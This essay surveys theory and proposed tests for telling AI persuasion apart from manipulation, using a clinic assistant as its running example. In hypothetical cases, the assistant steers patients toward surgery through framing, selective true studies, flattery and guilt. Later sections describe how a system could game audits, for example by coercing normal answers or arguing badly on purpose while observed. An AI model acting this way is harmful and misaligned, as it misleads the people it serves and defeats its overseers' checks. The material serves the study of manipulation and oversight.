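*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can control a rational listener's decision with a single truthful bit of information. In the paper's example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The prosecutor can choose the type of investigation but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation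 works.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best choice is a less accurate investigation, which returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

Among 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. A defendant with this result therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

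The result does not depend on how the judge breaks a tie at 50%. If the investigation returned "guilty" for 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, the probability of guilt would be 50.8%, and the judge would convict 59 people.

| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Information about guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 bits |
| Always finds the truth | 30% | 100% | 0.88 bits |
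| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% | 0.28 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information between the result and the defendant's actual guilt. Both investigations send a single "guilty" or "innocent", so a cap of one bit on the message allows both. A cap of half a bit on information about guilt would be worse, because it would forbid the investigation that always finds the truth and allow the one that convicts 30 innocent people. The bound on rare outcomes doesn't help either, since convictions would be common even if the judge received "guilty" or "innocent" at random.

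The same arithmetic applies to a clinic that earns money from operations. Suppose surgery would help 30% of patients, and patients choose it if they think it has at least an even chance of helping them. An assistant that knows which patients would benefit could recommend surgery to everyone it would help and to three in seven of the others. Then 60% of patients would have surgery, and half the operations would be useless.

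#### Why the judge's threshold matters

The judge's estimates of guilt must average 30% under any investigation, because 30% of defendants are guilty. In the prosecutor's best investigation, the estimate is 50% in 60 of 100 cases and zero in the other 40. The prosecutor gains because the verdict changes abruptly at 50%. Raising an estimate from 30% to 50% leads to a conviction, while lowering one from 30% to zero doesn't change the verdict, because the judge would have acquitted anyway. If the judge instead gave sentences in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average sentence would be the same under every investigation.

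A higher threshold for conviction also limits the prosecutor. If the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 90% probable, at least nine in ten convicted defendants must be guilty. Since only 30% of defendants are guilty, the conviction rate can't exceed 0.3/0.9, or 33%. Insisting on strong evidence before agreeing to an operation would protect a patient in a similar way, but capping the length of the advice would not.

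The example assumes that the prosecutor can commit in advance to an investigation and to reporting any result, which is unusual. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor openly chooses how much to learn and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows how many defendants are guilty, and still derives the prosecutor's best strategy when there are only two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence.

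A company that gives the same fixed model to millions of people has made a similar commitment. But its users rarely know what determines the model's advice, so they cannot discount it as accurately as the judge does. If the investigation always returned "guilty", a judge who did not discount that result would convict everybody.

### How much the listener can gain

The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge no better off. Without it, the judge acquits everybody and is right in 70% of cases. With it, out of 100 defendants, the judge is right about 30 of the 60 convicted and all 40 acquitted, which is again 70%. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines whether a listener gains more when there are several facts to learn.

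In this model, an AI system has access to the true answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. A person guesses the answers and tries to get as many right as possible. The system's objective is to get the person to guess "yes" as often as possible, whether or not that is correct. As in the courtroom example, the person is fully rational and knows how the system chooses its messages.

Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the system gives the advice that best serves its own goals, the person gets at most 1.5 times as many correct answers as they would by guessing alone. More precisely, the advice can raise the person's score at most halfway from what they would get by guessing alone to a perfect score.

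The proof starts by giving one point for each correct guess and another for each guess of "yes". A question whose true answer is "no" gives exactly one point, and one whose true answer is "yes" gives at most two. This limits the combined score, so the higher the system's score, the lower the person's can be.

The system can also guarantee itself a certain score by showing the person two sets of answers, the real one and a fictitious one drawn from the same distribution, without revealing which is real. If either set has "yes" for a question, the person thinks "yes" is at least as likely as "no", and the system gets the guess it wants. The system's best strategy must score at least this well, which limits what remains for the person.

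If the answers are independent, the person gains nothing from the system's advice, just as the judge gains nothing. The person can gain when the answers are correlated, because advice about one question then also reveals something about the others, so the system cannot tailor its advice on each question separately. In an example with six correlated answers, the person would get 3.1 right on average by guessing alone and 3.9 with the system's advice, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The system gets five guesses of "yes". If the answers were independent but each had the same probability as before, the system would get 5.8 such guesses and the person would still get 3.1 right.

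The best possible ratio lies between 39/31 and 3/2. Because 3/2 is a ceiling on the gain, neither figure means that a person will benefit. A rational listener never loses on average, because they can always ignore the advice. Real patients have no such guarantee and could end up with fewer correct beliefs than before.

### Finding the facts that persuade

A system can also persuade by choosing which true facts to mention. If it has 30 facts about a treatment, it can present about a billion different combinations of them, so the choice of facts can carry 30 bits of information. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

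In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) proves that deciding whether some subset of the available facts would raise a listener's belief in a claim above a given level is NP-complete. Checking a proposed subset is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of facts.

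Choosing which facts to present is difficult because each fact can change what the others imply. For example, a high success rate supports surgery until the patient learns that the surgeons operated only on young athletes. The system may therefore have to search through combinations of facts instead of judging them one at a time.

The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a persuasion problem. The puzzle is to choose groups from a collection so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group. Wojtowicz constructs a set of facts so that a selection of them makes the listener certain of the claim exactly when it solves the puzzle. A fast method for finding persuasive facts would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

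This result may help explain why law firms and advertisers employ so many skilled people, and why their audiences accept ready-made arguments instead of building their own. It offers patients little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and many practical cases are easy. An assistant with 200 patient reports could make surgery look good by sorting them by outcome and showing the best 10. The patient could easily check that those 10 reports support surgery, but not what the other 190 contain.

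### Long messages with little influence

How much a message can influence someone also depends on the reader. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measure "usable information", which counts only what a given reader can extract from a text. Encrypting a letter doesn't change how much information it contains in the usual sense, but a reader without the key can't use that information.

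An analysis of more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, measured how much each listing's text revealed about whether an AI model would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, this amount rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest increase possible. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information they could use. Counting the bits in the text would not reveal this difference between AI and human readers.

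A hospital could count the assistant's choices instead of the length of its replies. If a patient asks for the complete table of published success rates in alphabetical order, only one reply is correct. The table may take millions of bits to send, but the assistant has no choice in what it writes and so cannot use the table to steer the patient. If the patient asks for a short summary and four versions would be acceptable, the assistant's choice carries only two bits, but one of those versions may be enough to persuade every undecided patient to choose surgery.

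## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Suppose that 90% of a clinic's patients on blood thinners plan to take a common painkiller that can cause dangerous bleeding in combination with them. A doctor warns them, and only 10% go ahead. Now suppose that another group of patients is evenly split between two treatments. The hospital's AI assistant describes the worse treatment by its success rate and the better one by its failure rate, and the share choosing the worse one rises from 50% to 55%. None of the patients notices the wording. (The figures are invented.)

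The KL divergence is 1.758 nats for the doctor's warning and 0.005 nats for the assistant's wording, so any limit on KL divergence that permits the warning also permits the wording. A rule that allows only the warning must also depend on how the influence works, whether the person knows about it, or whether it leaves them worse off. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of these separates manipulation from persuasion.

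### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on people's decisions that targets and exploits their weaknesses as decision-makers. These weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as reacting differently to a 90% success rate than to a 10% failure rate, and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a debt. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what affected their decision. People who know about an influence can take it into account.

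On this view, lying is one kind of manipulation. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it openly helps people think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers, though the benefit may justify it.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a holiday in New York. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones, but Janice's father isn't trying to hide anything.

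Klenk grants that covertness has one advantage as a criterion for manipulation. It separates manipulation from coercion, since a victim of coercion, such as someone being robbed, knows about the threat. Anyone who accepts that manipulation can be open has to distinguish the two some other way.

Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation threatens people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

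### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most other definitions into three groups.

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising as popularly imagined but hardly any everyday manipulation, because people usually think about what a manipulator tells them. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, including graphic pictures of the effects of smoking and even dressing well for a job interview.

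Some philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator leads someone into a false belief, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or too much attention to something minor. They disagree about whether the belief or feeling must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator must think it is. This matters for AI systems because an auditor can more easily measure how often a language model leads people into faulty beliefs or feelings than find out whether the model "thinks" they are faulty.

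Definitions based on trickery leave out nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. A third group of definitions covers these by describing manipulation as pressure that attaches unwelcome consequences to refusal but falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor might make clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation.

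Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle proposes that both work by causing mistakes. A tricked person has a faulty belief or feeling, and a pressured person acts against their own better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition is possible. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree that depends on features such as exploiting weaknesses, lack of transparency and unwanted effects.

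### Indifference to a person's reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence by whatever method works, chosen without any aim of showing people the reasons they have to believe or act. Klenk used to call this carelessness, but changed the term to "indifference" because many manipulators plan with great care.

Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she expects these to win the election. Klenk still counts this as manipulation. The definition also applies to machines without assuming that they have intentions. A video recommender's function is to keep people watching, and it selects videos regardless of whether they give people any reason to watch.

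The definition may be too broad, since most systems trained on clicks or approval could count as manipulative, including those that give accurate and useful answers. Klenk acknowledges this risk and suggests comparing the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. But Gorin's politician could pass this test, because an honest politician might use the same arguments. A better test would change which methods work and check whether the choice of method changes too. If the politician would switch to scare stories as soon as they won more votes, she was indifferent to revealing reasons all along. A developer could test an assistant similarly by retraining it with simulated patients who respond to fear instead of evidence.

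### The process of persuasion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines manipulation by features of the AI system's output. Manipulative output is likely to influence people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The evidence must also suit the listener, so overwhelming a patient with technical terms would not qualify.

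This definition doesn't require manipulation to be intentional or covert. It doesn't require a bad result either, because El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. For example, good arguments might persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal that the child turns out to be allergic to. The outcome is harmful, but the persuasion was not manipulative.

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, focus on how an AI influences people, partly because the outcomes vary so much. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one person and harm another who is already underweight. They rank methods by how much they risk harming people's decision-making. Deception and tactics such as fearmongering pose the highest risk, while building rapport, seeming human and changing how choices are presented pose a moderate risk. Personalisation poses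 the lowest, since fitting a sound argument to somebody's interests can help them reason.

They call this ranking inexact and admit that real conversations mix methods. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and also shame a client about their body. The line between using a mental shortcut and exploiting it is also unclear. Most patients rely on a shortcut when they trust a doctor's recommendation, and a good doctor expects them to.

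### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues examine four properties that existing definitions of manipulation rely on and ask how researchers could measure each one. They do not choose a single definition.

Researchers can draw a causal diagram to find out whether a system has an incentive to influence people, meaning that influencing them would raise its reward. If a clinic rewards its assistant for every operation booked, one path runs from the assistant's reply, through the patient's fear of waiting, to the booking and the reward.

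Real training setups are often hard to draw this way. An incentive also doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. And a language model can manipulate people without being rewarded for it, by imitating manipulative passages in its training text.

**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as planning how that behaviour will serve an objective. Under one proposed definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is the hardest part to establish, because a language model's expectations are not readily accessible. Another way to test for intent is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.

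To measure covertness, researchers could ask people whether they knew how a system was trying to change them. But people may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could also measure covertness indirectly, by testing how well users can predict the system's behaviour.

It is also unclear whether covert influence requires people to be unaware of the AI system's presence, the way it chooses replies, or its training. Few patients could explain how a developer trained an assistant, so the last standard would make almost all AI influence covert. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, and coercion if the person knows but does not assent. Janice's case doesn't fit this division neatly, because she doesn't welcome the guilt trip but is still free to go to New York.

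**Harm.** On one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline and a judgement about what "better off" means. Carroll and colleagues suggest relying partly on people's own views. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But the system may have influenced that approval.

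Defining manipulation as necessarily harmful would exclude manipulation that does good. Registering people as organ donors unless they object greatly increases the number of donors, mostly because people tend to keep the default. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say bypassing people's deliberation is itself harmful.

### Eight cases

The table applies six of these definitions to the two opening cases and six harder ones. In every case except the doctor and the beneficial lie, a private clinic has trained the assistant to increase bookings for a treatment that is worse for the patient. "Non-rational influence" is the looser version of bypassing reason. The philosophers and researchers discuss some of these cases themselves, and the other verdicts follow from their definitions.

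| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Non-rational influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor warns patients about bleeding | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| The assistant describes the worse treatment by its success rate and the better one by its failure rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It cites only the true studies that favour surgery | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
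| It tells a true, moving story about a patient who regretted waiting | No | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Depends |
| The booking form has surgery already selected | Depends | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Depends |
| It insincerely praises the patient's judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It announces that it wants to persuade the patient, then uses guilt | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
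| It lies to get a patient to a check-up that saves her life | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All the definitions except pressure separate the two opening cases, but no two of them agree on all eight.

**Selective evidence** can stop someone from flying if, as in an example from Carroll and colleagues, they hear only about real recent plane crashes. The non-rational account doesn't cover this case because the person is reasoning from true facts. But every reply omits something, so a rule against selection would need a standard, such as whether the missing evidence would have changed the person's mind. It also matters whether the person knows about the selection. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, so this would not be manipulation under the hidden-influence account.

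A moving story is acceptable on the trickery account if the fear it causes is proportionate to the risk. A true story about a patient who regretted waiting is misleading if only one patient in a thousand feels that regret. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion can be part of good reasoning, but list stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy.

Whether a default setting is manipulative depends on whether patients notice the preselected box and whether they take it for medical advice. People who defend such nudges often argue that every choice has to be presented somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway carriage can't avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

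Flattery counts as hidden influence if the patient takes the praise at face value. Sincere praise is not trickery, but on Klenk's account it is still manipulation if the assistant uses it only because it increases bookings.

Under the hidden-influence account, openly trying to influence someone is not manipulation, even if making them feel guilty works just as well once they have been told. A rule based only on covertness would therefore let the clinic comply by displaying a notice. If the assistant announced its aim and then described the evidence fairly to the patient, this would count as manipulation only under the indifference account.

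**The beneficial lie** is manipulation on four of the accounts, though Susser and colleagues would allow that its benefit might justify it. It is not manipulation on the non-rational account, because the patient reasons sensibly from a false belief. It also would not count under a definition that required harm, and might not under Barnhill's version of trickery, in which the influence is typically against the person's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common view that even justified manipulation is worse than an honest method that would have worked. The assistant should have explained the symptoms if that would have brought the patient in.

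Under the indifference account, everything the assistant does here counts as manipulation, because what matters is why the assistant acts. Even repeating the doctor's warning word for word would be manipulation if the clinic's assistant did it only because it increased bookings. An auditor could not detect this from the text alone.

### Whether an AI system must intend to manipulate

The main argument for requiring intent is that accidents would otherwise count as manipulation. A system trying out random replies during training might produce one guilt trip and never repeat it. Carroll and colleagues think it would be wrong to call this manipulation, even if the reply were covert, harmful and rewarded. Knowing whether a system intends its influence may also help developers predict what it will do next, since a system that plans its influence may find another method when a developer blocks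 the first.

Even people can manipulate without clearly intending to. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want to get one's way and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne, another philosopher, gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this.

The case for requiring intent is weaker still for software. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. The algorithm might settle on a page that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it, even though customers would see the same page in either case.

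Some philosophers say that such software manipulates only in a looser sense. Another option is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation, which avoids having to decide whether a machine has intentions. Carroll and colleagues also hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems, even when the systems behave unpredictably.

The case against requiring intent in a limit on AI influence is stronger than the case for it. If intent were required, a company could defend itself by pointing out that nobody can prove what its model intended. An auditor can rule out accidents more simply by checking whether the behaviour recurs. One guilt trip in 100,000 conversations may be an accident, but one in every 20 conversations with anxious patients is a pattern, whether or not the system planned it. Evidence of intent would still be useful for deciding how to fix the system.

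### What a formula could capture

Covertness is partly measurable. The philosopher Alan Strudler describes manipulation as influence that works only because the person is unaware of it. The hospital could repeat the comparison of the two treatments and explain the wording's influence to a random half of patients. If 55% choose the worse treatment without the explanation and 51% with it, four of the five percentage points added by the wording depended on patients not noticing its influence. Some patients might overreact to the explanation, though, and the test would miss an open guilt trip.

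Researchers can test for non-rational influence by giving two groups the same facts in different words. Patients who hear that an operation has a 90% survival rate should make the same choices as those who hear that it has a 10% death rate. The KL divergence between the two groups' choices would measure the effect of the wording alone. But someone must first decide whether the two messages contain the same facts, which is easy for percentages but hard for stories.

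A formula could measure trickery by comparing what patients believe after reading only the studies an AI assistant chose with what they believe after reading all of them. No such comparison is possible for guilt, because studies can't establish how guilty someone should feel. Pressure can be measured when refusing means losing money or time, as with a cancellation fee, but not when it means disappointing one's father.

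Indifference is harder to capture. A developer can check whether the training reward includes anything about giving people reasons, but adding such a term would require a definition of a good reason, and Klenk leaves open exactly what revealing reasons involves.

El-Sayed and colleagues suggest training software to recognise manipulative methods from labelled examples. An auditor could then count how often those methods occur. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a text-safety classifier that performed well after training on as few as 80 examples, but warn that classifiers working from only a few examples, or none, are easy to exploit. The count would also depend on what the labellers regarded as manipulation.

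A formula for harm needs a scale of how good each outcome is. Almost everyone agrees that dangerous bleeding is worse than back pain, so the doctor's warning scores well on any reasonable scale. But people disagree about whether surgery or physiotherapy is better.

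## Formal tests that allow informing but not manipulating

An influence limit could exclude changes that come from learning something and count only the rest. The doctor's warning about bleeding would barely count, because nearly all of its effect comes from the fact itself. When an assistant's wording moves patients towards the worse of two treatments, the whole change would count, because they have learned nothing that would justify it. To apply this limit, an auditor has to know what people would believe or do if someone simply informed them.

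### Why true statements are not enough

A simpler rule, that an AI system may say anything true, would still allow manipulation. *How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on LessWrong, argues that explaining and manipulating use the same methods. An honest expert simplifies, leaves out details and stresses the points that help the listener. A manipulator does all of this too, and can mislead people using only true facts by choosing their order. The post suggests that the only difference may be whether the listener understands the situation better afterwards. But understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding a system for producing understanding would mean rewarding it for putting people into a particular state of mind. One commenter replies that teachers measure understanding well enough.

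Another commenter shows that people can understand more and still end up worse off. Suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines, expecting the first to pay 1 on average and the second to pay 2. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, so both estimates are too high, but the learner picks the better machine. Somebody then shows the learner a long run of genuine results from the second machine. The learner's estimate for that machine falls to about 2/3, which is correct, while the estimate for the first stays at 1. The learner switches to the first machine and earns an average of 1/2 per turn instead of 2/3.

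Every observation was true, and the learner's beliefs became more accurate. The commenter would call this manipulation if somebody did it on purpose. An assistant could do the same to a patient who expects surgery to work in 90% of cases and physiotherapy in 80%, when the true figures are 70% and 60%. If the assistant corrects only the figure for surgery, the patient chooses physiotherapy and has a chance of recovery ten percentage points lower than with surgery.

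The discussion also covers a possible remedy: choosing facts by their value of information, which is how much a listener can expect their decisions to improve from learning a fact. By the learner's own estimates, finding out the second machine's true average is worth about 0.08 per turn, because the machine might pay less than 1 and the learner could then switch. But the learner actually loses 0.17 per turn by finding out. The value of information can never be negative when calculated from the listener's own beliefs, so it cannot reveal this kind of harm.

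The post concludes that no sharp boundary separates manipulation from explanation, although developers could still ban extreme practices. The commenter who mentioned slot machines replies that the post shows only that naive definitions fail.

### Comparison with a plain statement

Another proposal on LessWrong compares what an AI system does with a plain statement of the same information. The aim was to let a system inform its developers without manipulating them, since a system that had to avoid all influence might hide from them. The criterion is

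HCH(q)|a ≈ HCH(x, q)|null

where a is the system's action, "null" means that it does nothing, x is a statement and q is a question drawn from a chosen set. The left side is the answer an idealised version of the person would give after the action. The right side is the answer the same idealised person would give if the system had done nothing and the question had come with the statement x attached. If the two sides match across the set of questions, the action influenced the person only by conveying x.

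*Humans Consulting HCH* (HCH, a recursive abbreviation) describes a person who can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that person would. The person being imitated has such a machine too, and so on without end. A patient deciding about surgery could ask one copy of themselves to read the clinical trials and another to think through taking six weeks off work, and each copy could pass parts of its task to further copies. *Humans Consulting HCH* calls this the best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also "pretty problematic". Nobody can build the ideal version, and a practical one would rely on software that predicts the person's answers, so it could be no more capable than that software.

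Suppose that, on this kind of reflection, 50% of patients would choose surgery if the assistant did nothing and 60% would choose it after reading a plain statement of the success rates. After a conversation in which the assistant gives the same rates but dwells on one patient who regretted waiting, 75% would choose it. The proposal doesn't define "≈", but a KL budget could define it. The divergence between the conversation and the plain statement is 0.050 nats, and only this would count against the assistant, not the 0.131 nats between the conversation and doing nothing.

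The proposal uses HCH instead of, say, a simulation of the person thinking for an hour, because its author most wanted to protect people's long-term preferences, and HCH might capture them. But an idealised patient who hears that one treatment has a 90% success rate can ask a copy to work out the failure rate, so the wording may not sway them at all. The assistant would then pass even if its wording had swayed real patients.

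#### Objections to the criterion

Most of the objections in the discussion concern ways for a system to pass while still doing harm.

A small average change in the answers can have large effects. Suppose the set contains 1,000 questions, one of which is whether the assistant should be allowed to prescribe drugs without a doctor. If the assistant raises the chance of a "yes" to that question from 1% to 99% and changes no other answer, the divergence is 4.5 nats for that question but 0.0045 nats on average. Under the proposal, the set would include questions about whether people approve of the system's own conduct, but somebody would still have to think of the right questions in advance.

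A system could also manipulate people heavily, take their resources for its own purposes, and then coerce them into giving normal answers. The commenter who raises this suggests measuring impact by adding up the changes along the way instead of comparing the start with the end, much as one would measure the distance travelled on a journey. The running total of KL divergence over many messages works similarly, since later messages cannot reduce it.

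The main difficulty is the choice of x. If the system may use any statement that makes the two sides match, it could threaten someone with a gun and still pass, as long as some argument would have left the person in the same state of mind. The statement itself may also be manipulative, as the proposal acknowledges. In the earlier example, x could give the true success rate of surgery but omit that of physiotherapy. The patient would make the same mistake after reading x in a leaflet, so the assistant would pass. The criterion detects manipulation that goes beyond the statement, such as threats or flattery, but the statement itself needs a separate check.

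One commenter asks why a system that can predict HCH's answers should not just ask HCH what to do. The author hopes it would be easier for a system to show that a plan changes those answers only through certain information than to work out the answers, but admits he has no strong argument for this. Either way, the system would be predicting the judgements used to assess its conduct, and an error in its model of the person could hide its influence.

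### What people would endorse with full information

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) replaces the idealised person with a real one in conditions that an experimenter could roughly arrange. People are in "semi-ideal conditions" for a question or choice if they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as everything on the public internet, and have had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices.

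These conditions do not require anyone to reason well or reach the truth. Tarsney avoids a stricter standard because it would invite paternalism. A system that aimed to give people correct beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to preserve the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

The word "endorse" covers cases where informed people would advise something they would not do themselves. A patient who had read everything about slipped discs might not need a second opinion, but would still advise their less informed self to get one.

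#### Measuring the distance

For beliefs, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of distance such as KL divergence. Suppose a patient thinks surgery has a 40% chance of relieving the pain, but would put the chance at 70% under semi-ideal conditions. The table shows the KL divergence between the semi-ideal belief (the first argument) and the patient's belief after different statements by the assistant.

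| Patient's belief | Distance in percentage points | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, before any statement | 30 | 0.184 |
| 30% | 40 | 0.339 |
| 60% | 10 | 0.022 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.154 |
| 95% | 25 | 0.324 |

A statement that lowers the belief to 30% is deceptive by both measures. One that raises it to 90% overshoots but is not deceptive by either measure, because it still leaves the patient closer to 70% than before. One that raises it to 95% is deceptive only by KL divergence, which heavily penalises near-certainty about something doubtful.

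Under Tarsney's simpler test for choices, a statement is manipulative if it tends to make people pick an option that they would, if fully informed, consider worse than the one they would have picked without the statement.

Unlike a KL limit, this test distinguishes the doctor's warning from the assistant's wording. Whatever the size of each change, the warning moves patients towards what they would endorse and the wording moves them away from it. The slot-machine trick of showing results only from the second machine also counts as manipulative, even though it corrects a belief, because a learner who saw results from both machines would endorse playing the second.

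Tarsney accepts judging influence by its results. On this view, a lie that gets a patient to a life-saving check-up is deceptive about whatever the lie concerns, but it isn't manipulative if the patient would endorse going. Similarly, someone may trust a reliable system without thinking and still end up with beliefs they would endorse. Influence can also be manipulative without being covert.

The standard gives an awkward result when evidence would not persuade someone. Suppose a patient would still believe in weeks of bed rest after reading every study on slipped discs. An assistant that talked the patient out of this belief would count as deceptive, even if all its arguments were sound.

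#### Running the test

Tarsney would test a system by measuring people's beliefs and choices before they use it, after they use it, and under the best available approximation of semi-ideal conditions, so the people themselves are the judges. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with many people and questions, preferably including cases where somebody has told the system to deceive. Tarsney estimates that evaluating one model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and considers this unrealistic at scale because companies can cheaply produce many variants.

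Tarsney therefore suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. Developers could train these "defensive systems" to affect people's beliefs the way long inquiry does, and would need to collect the human data only once for each generation of AI. Whether a statement counts as misleading would then depend on a model's prediction of what people would endorse.

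Such a system might be able to counter a deceiver more capable than itself. Tarsney argues that it is generally easier to lead people towards beliefs they would endorse on reflection than away from them, partly because a liar has to keep each new claim consistent with earlier ones. Most scams, for example, fool only a tiny share of the people they target. This offers less protection when one mistake is enough to cause harm, and Tarsney accepts that a dangerous AI system might need only one or two successful deceptions.

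A company could game the test by changing the evidence. If a clinic filled the internet with favourable articles about surgery, patients given weeks to read might endorse the surgery. Nobody can read everything, so the result would also depend on who chose what the patients read. And a system could be honest about the tested questions but mislead people about others.

### Methods that can convince people of anything

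Another test is whether an AI system under some restriction, such as being allowed only to chat, can still convince any human of any belief. In a comment under his LessWrong post *Hacking humans*, Armstrong (2017) argues that if it can, the restriction does not limit the system's power enough, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. This test needs neither an idealised nor a well-informed person.

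The argument came out of an exchange about how an AI system differs from a very persuasive human. Armstrong notes that people often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. They accept a calm twenty-minute conversation, distrust speeches to an excited mob, and condemn keeping someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message. An AI system might achieve the effects of the worst methods through calm conversation alone, in which case restricting its methods would offer little protection.

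If a method of persuasion works equally well for true and false claims, being convinced by it is no evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a system argues for a claim without regard to whether it is true, and the claim is equally likely to be true or false. If the system convinces 80% of listeners when the claim is true and 20% when it is false, a convinced listener has an 80% chance of being right. If the rate for false claims rises to 60%, that chance falls to 57%. If it rises to 80%, the chance is 50%, the same as before the listener heard the argument.

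Researchers could apply the idea by having a system argue for a claim to one random group of people and against it to another. A system that succeeded equally well with both groups would fail the test whether or not the claim was true, so researchers wouldn't need to know the truth or judge which influence is good. Armstrong reports no such experiment.

The test assesses what a system could do, so an honest system with great persuasive power would fail it even if it argued only for the truth. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a chat-only restriction makes a system safe, but failing the test doesn't show that any particular conversation was manipulative. A system could also cheat by deliberately arguing badly for false claims while researchers were watching.

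A restriction can pass this test and still be inadequate, because Armstrong calls the condition sufficient but not necessary for inadequacy. An assistant that could never persuade patients that the moon is made of cheese might still persuade them to have any operation a clinic wanted to sell.

Another participant objects that effectiveness cannot be the only reason people condemn brainwashing, and asks whether Armstrong would also want to stop AI systems from changing people as much as universities change students. Armstrong agrees that there are other reasons. A university would pass his test anyway, because it changes many students' values but could not make all of them believe whatever it chose.

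### Comparison with organised deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of AI systems with that of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens gives its views on some policies. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, before giving their views again.

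This is close to a practical version of Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions because participants have information and time to think, although they also influence each other. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that this is a fair way to change minds. If an AI system shifts opinions in the same directions as this process does, Hewitt and colleagues take that as initial evidence that its influence is acceptable.

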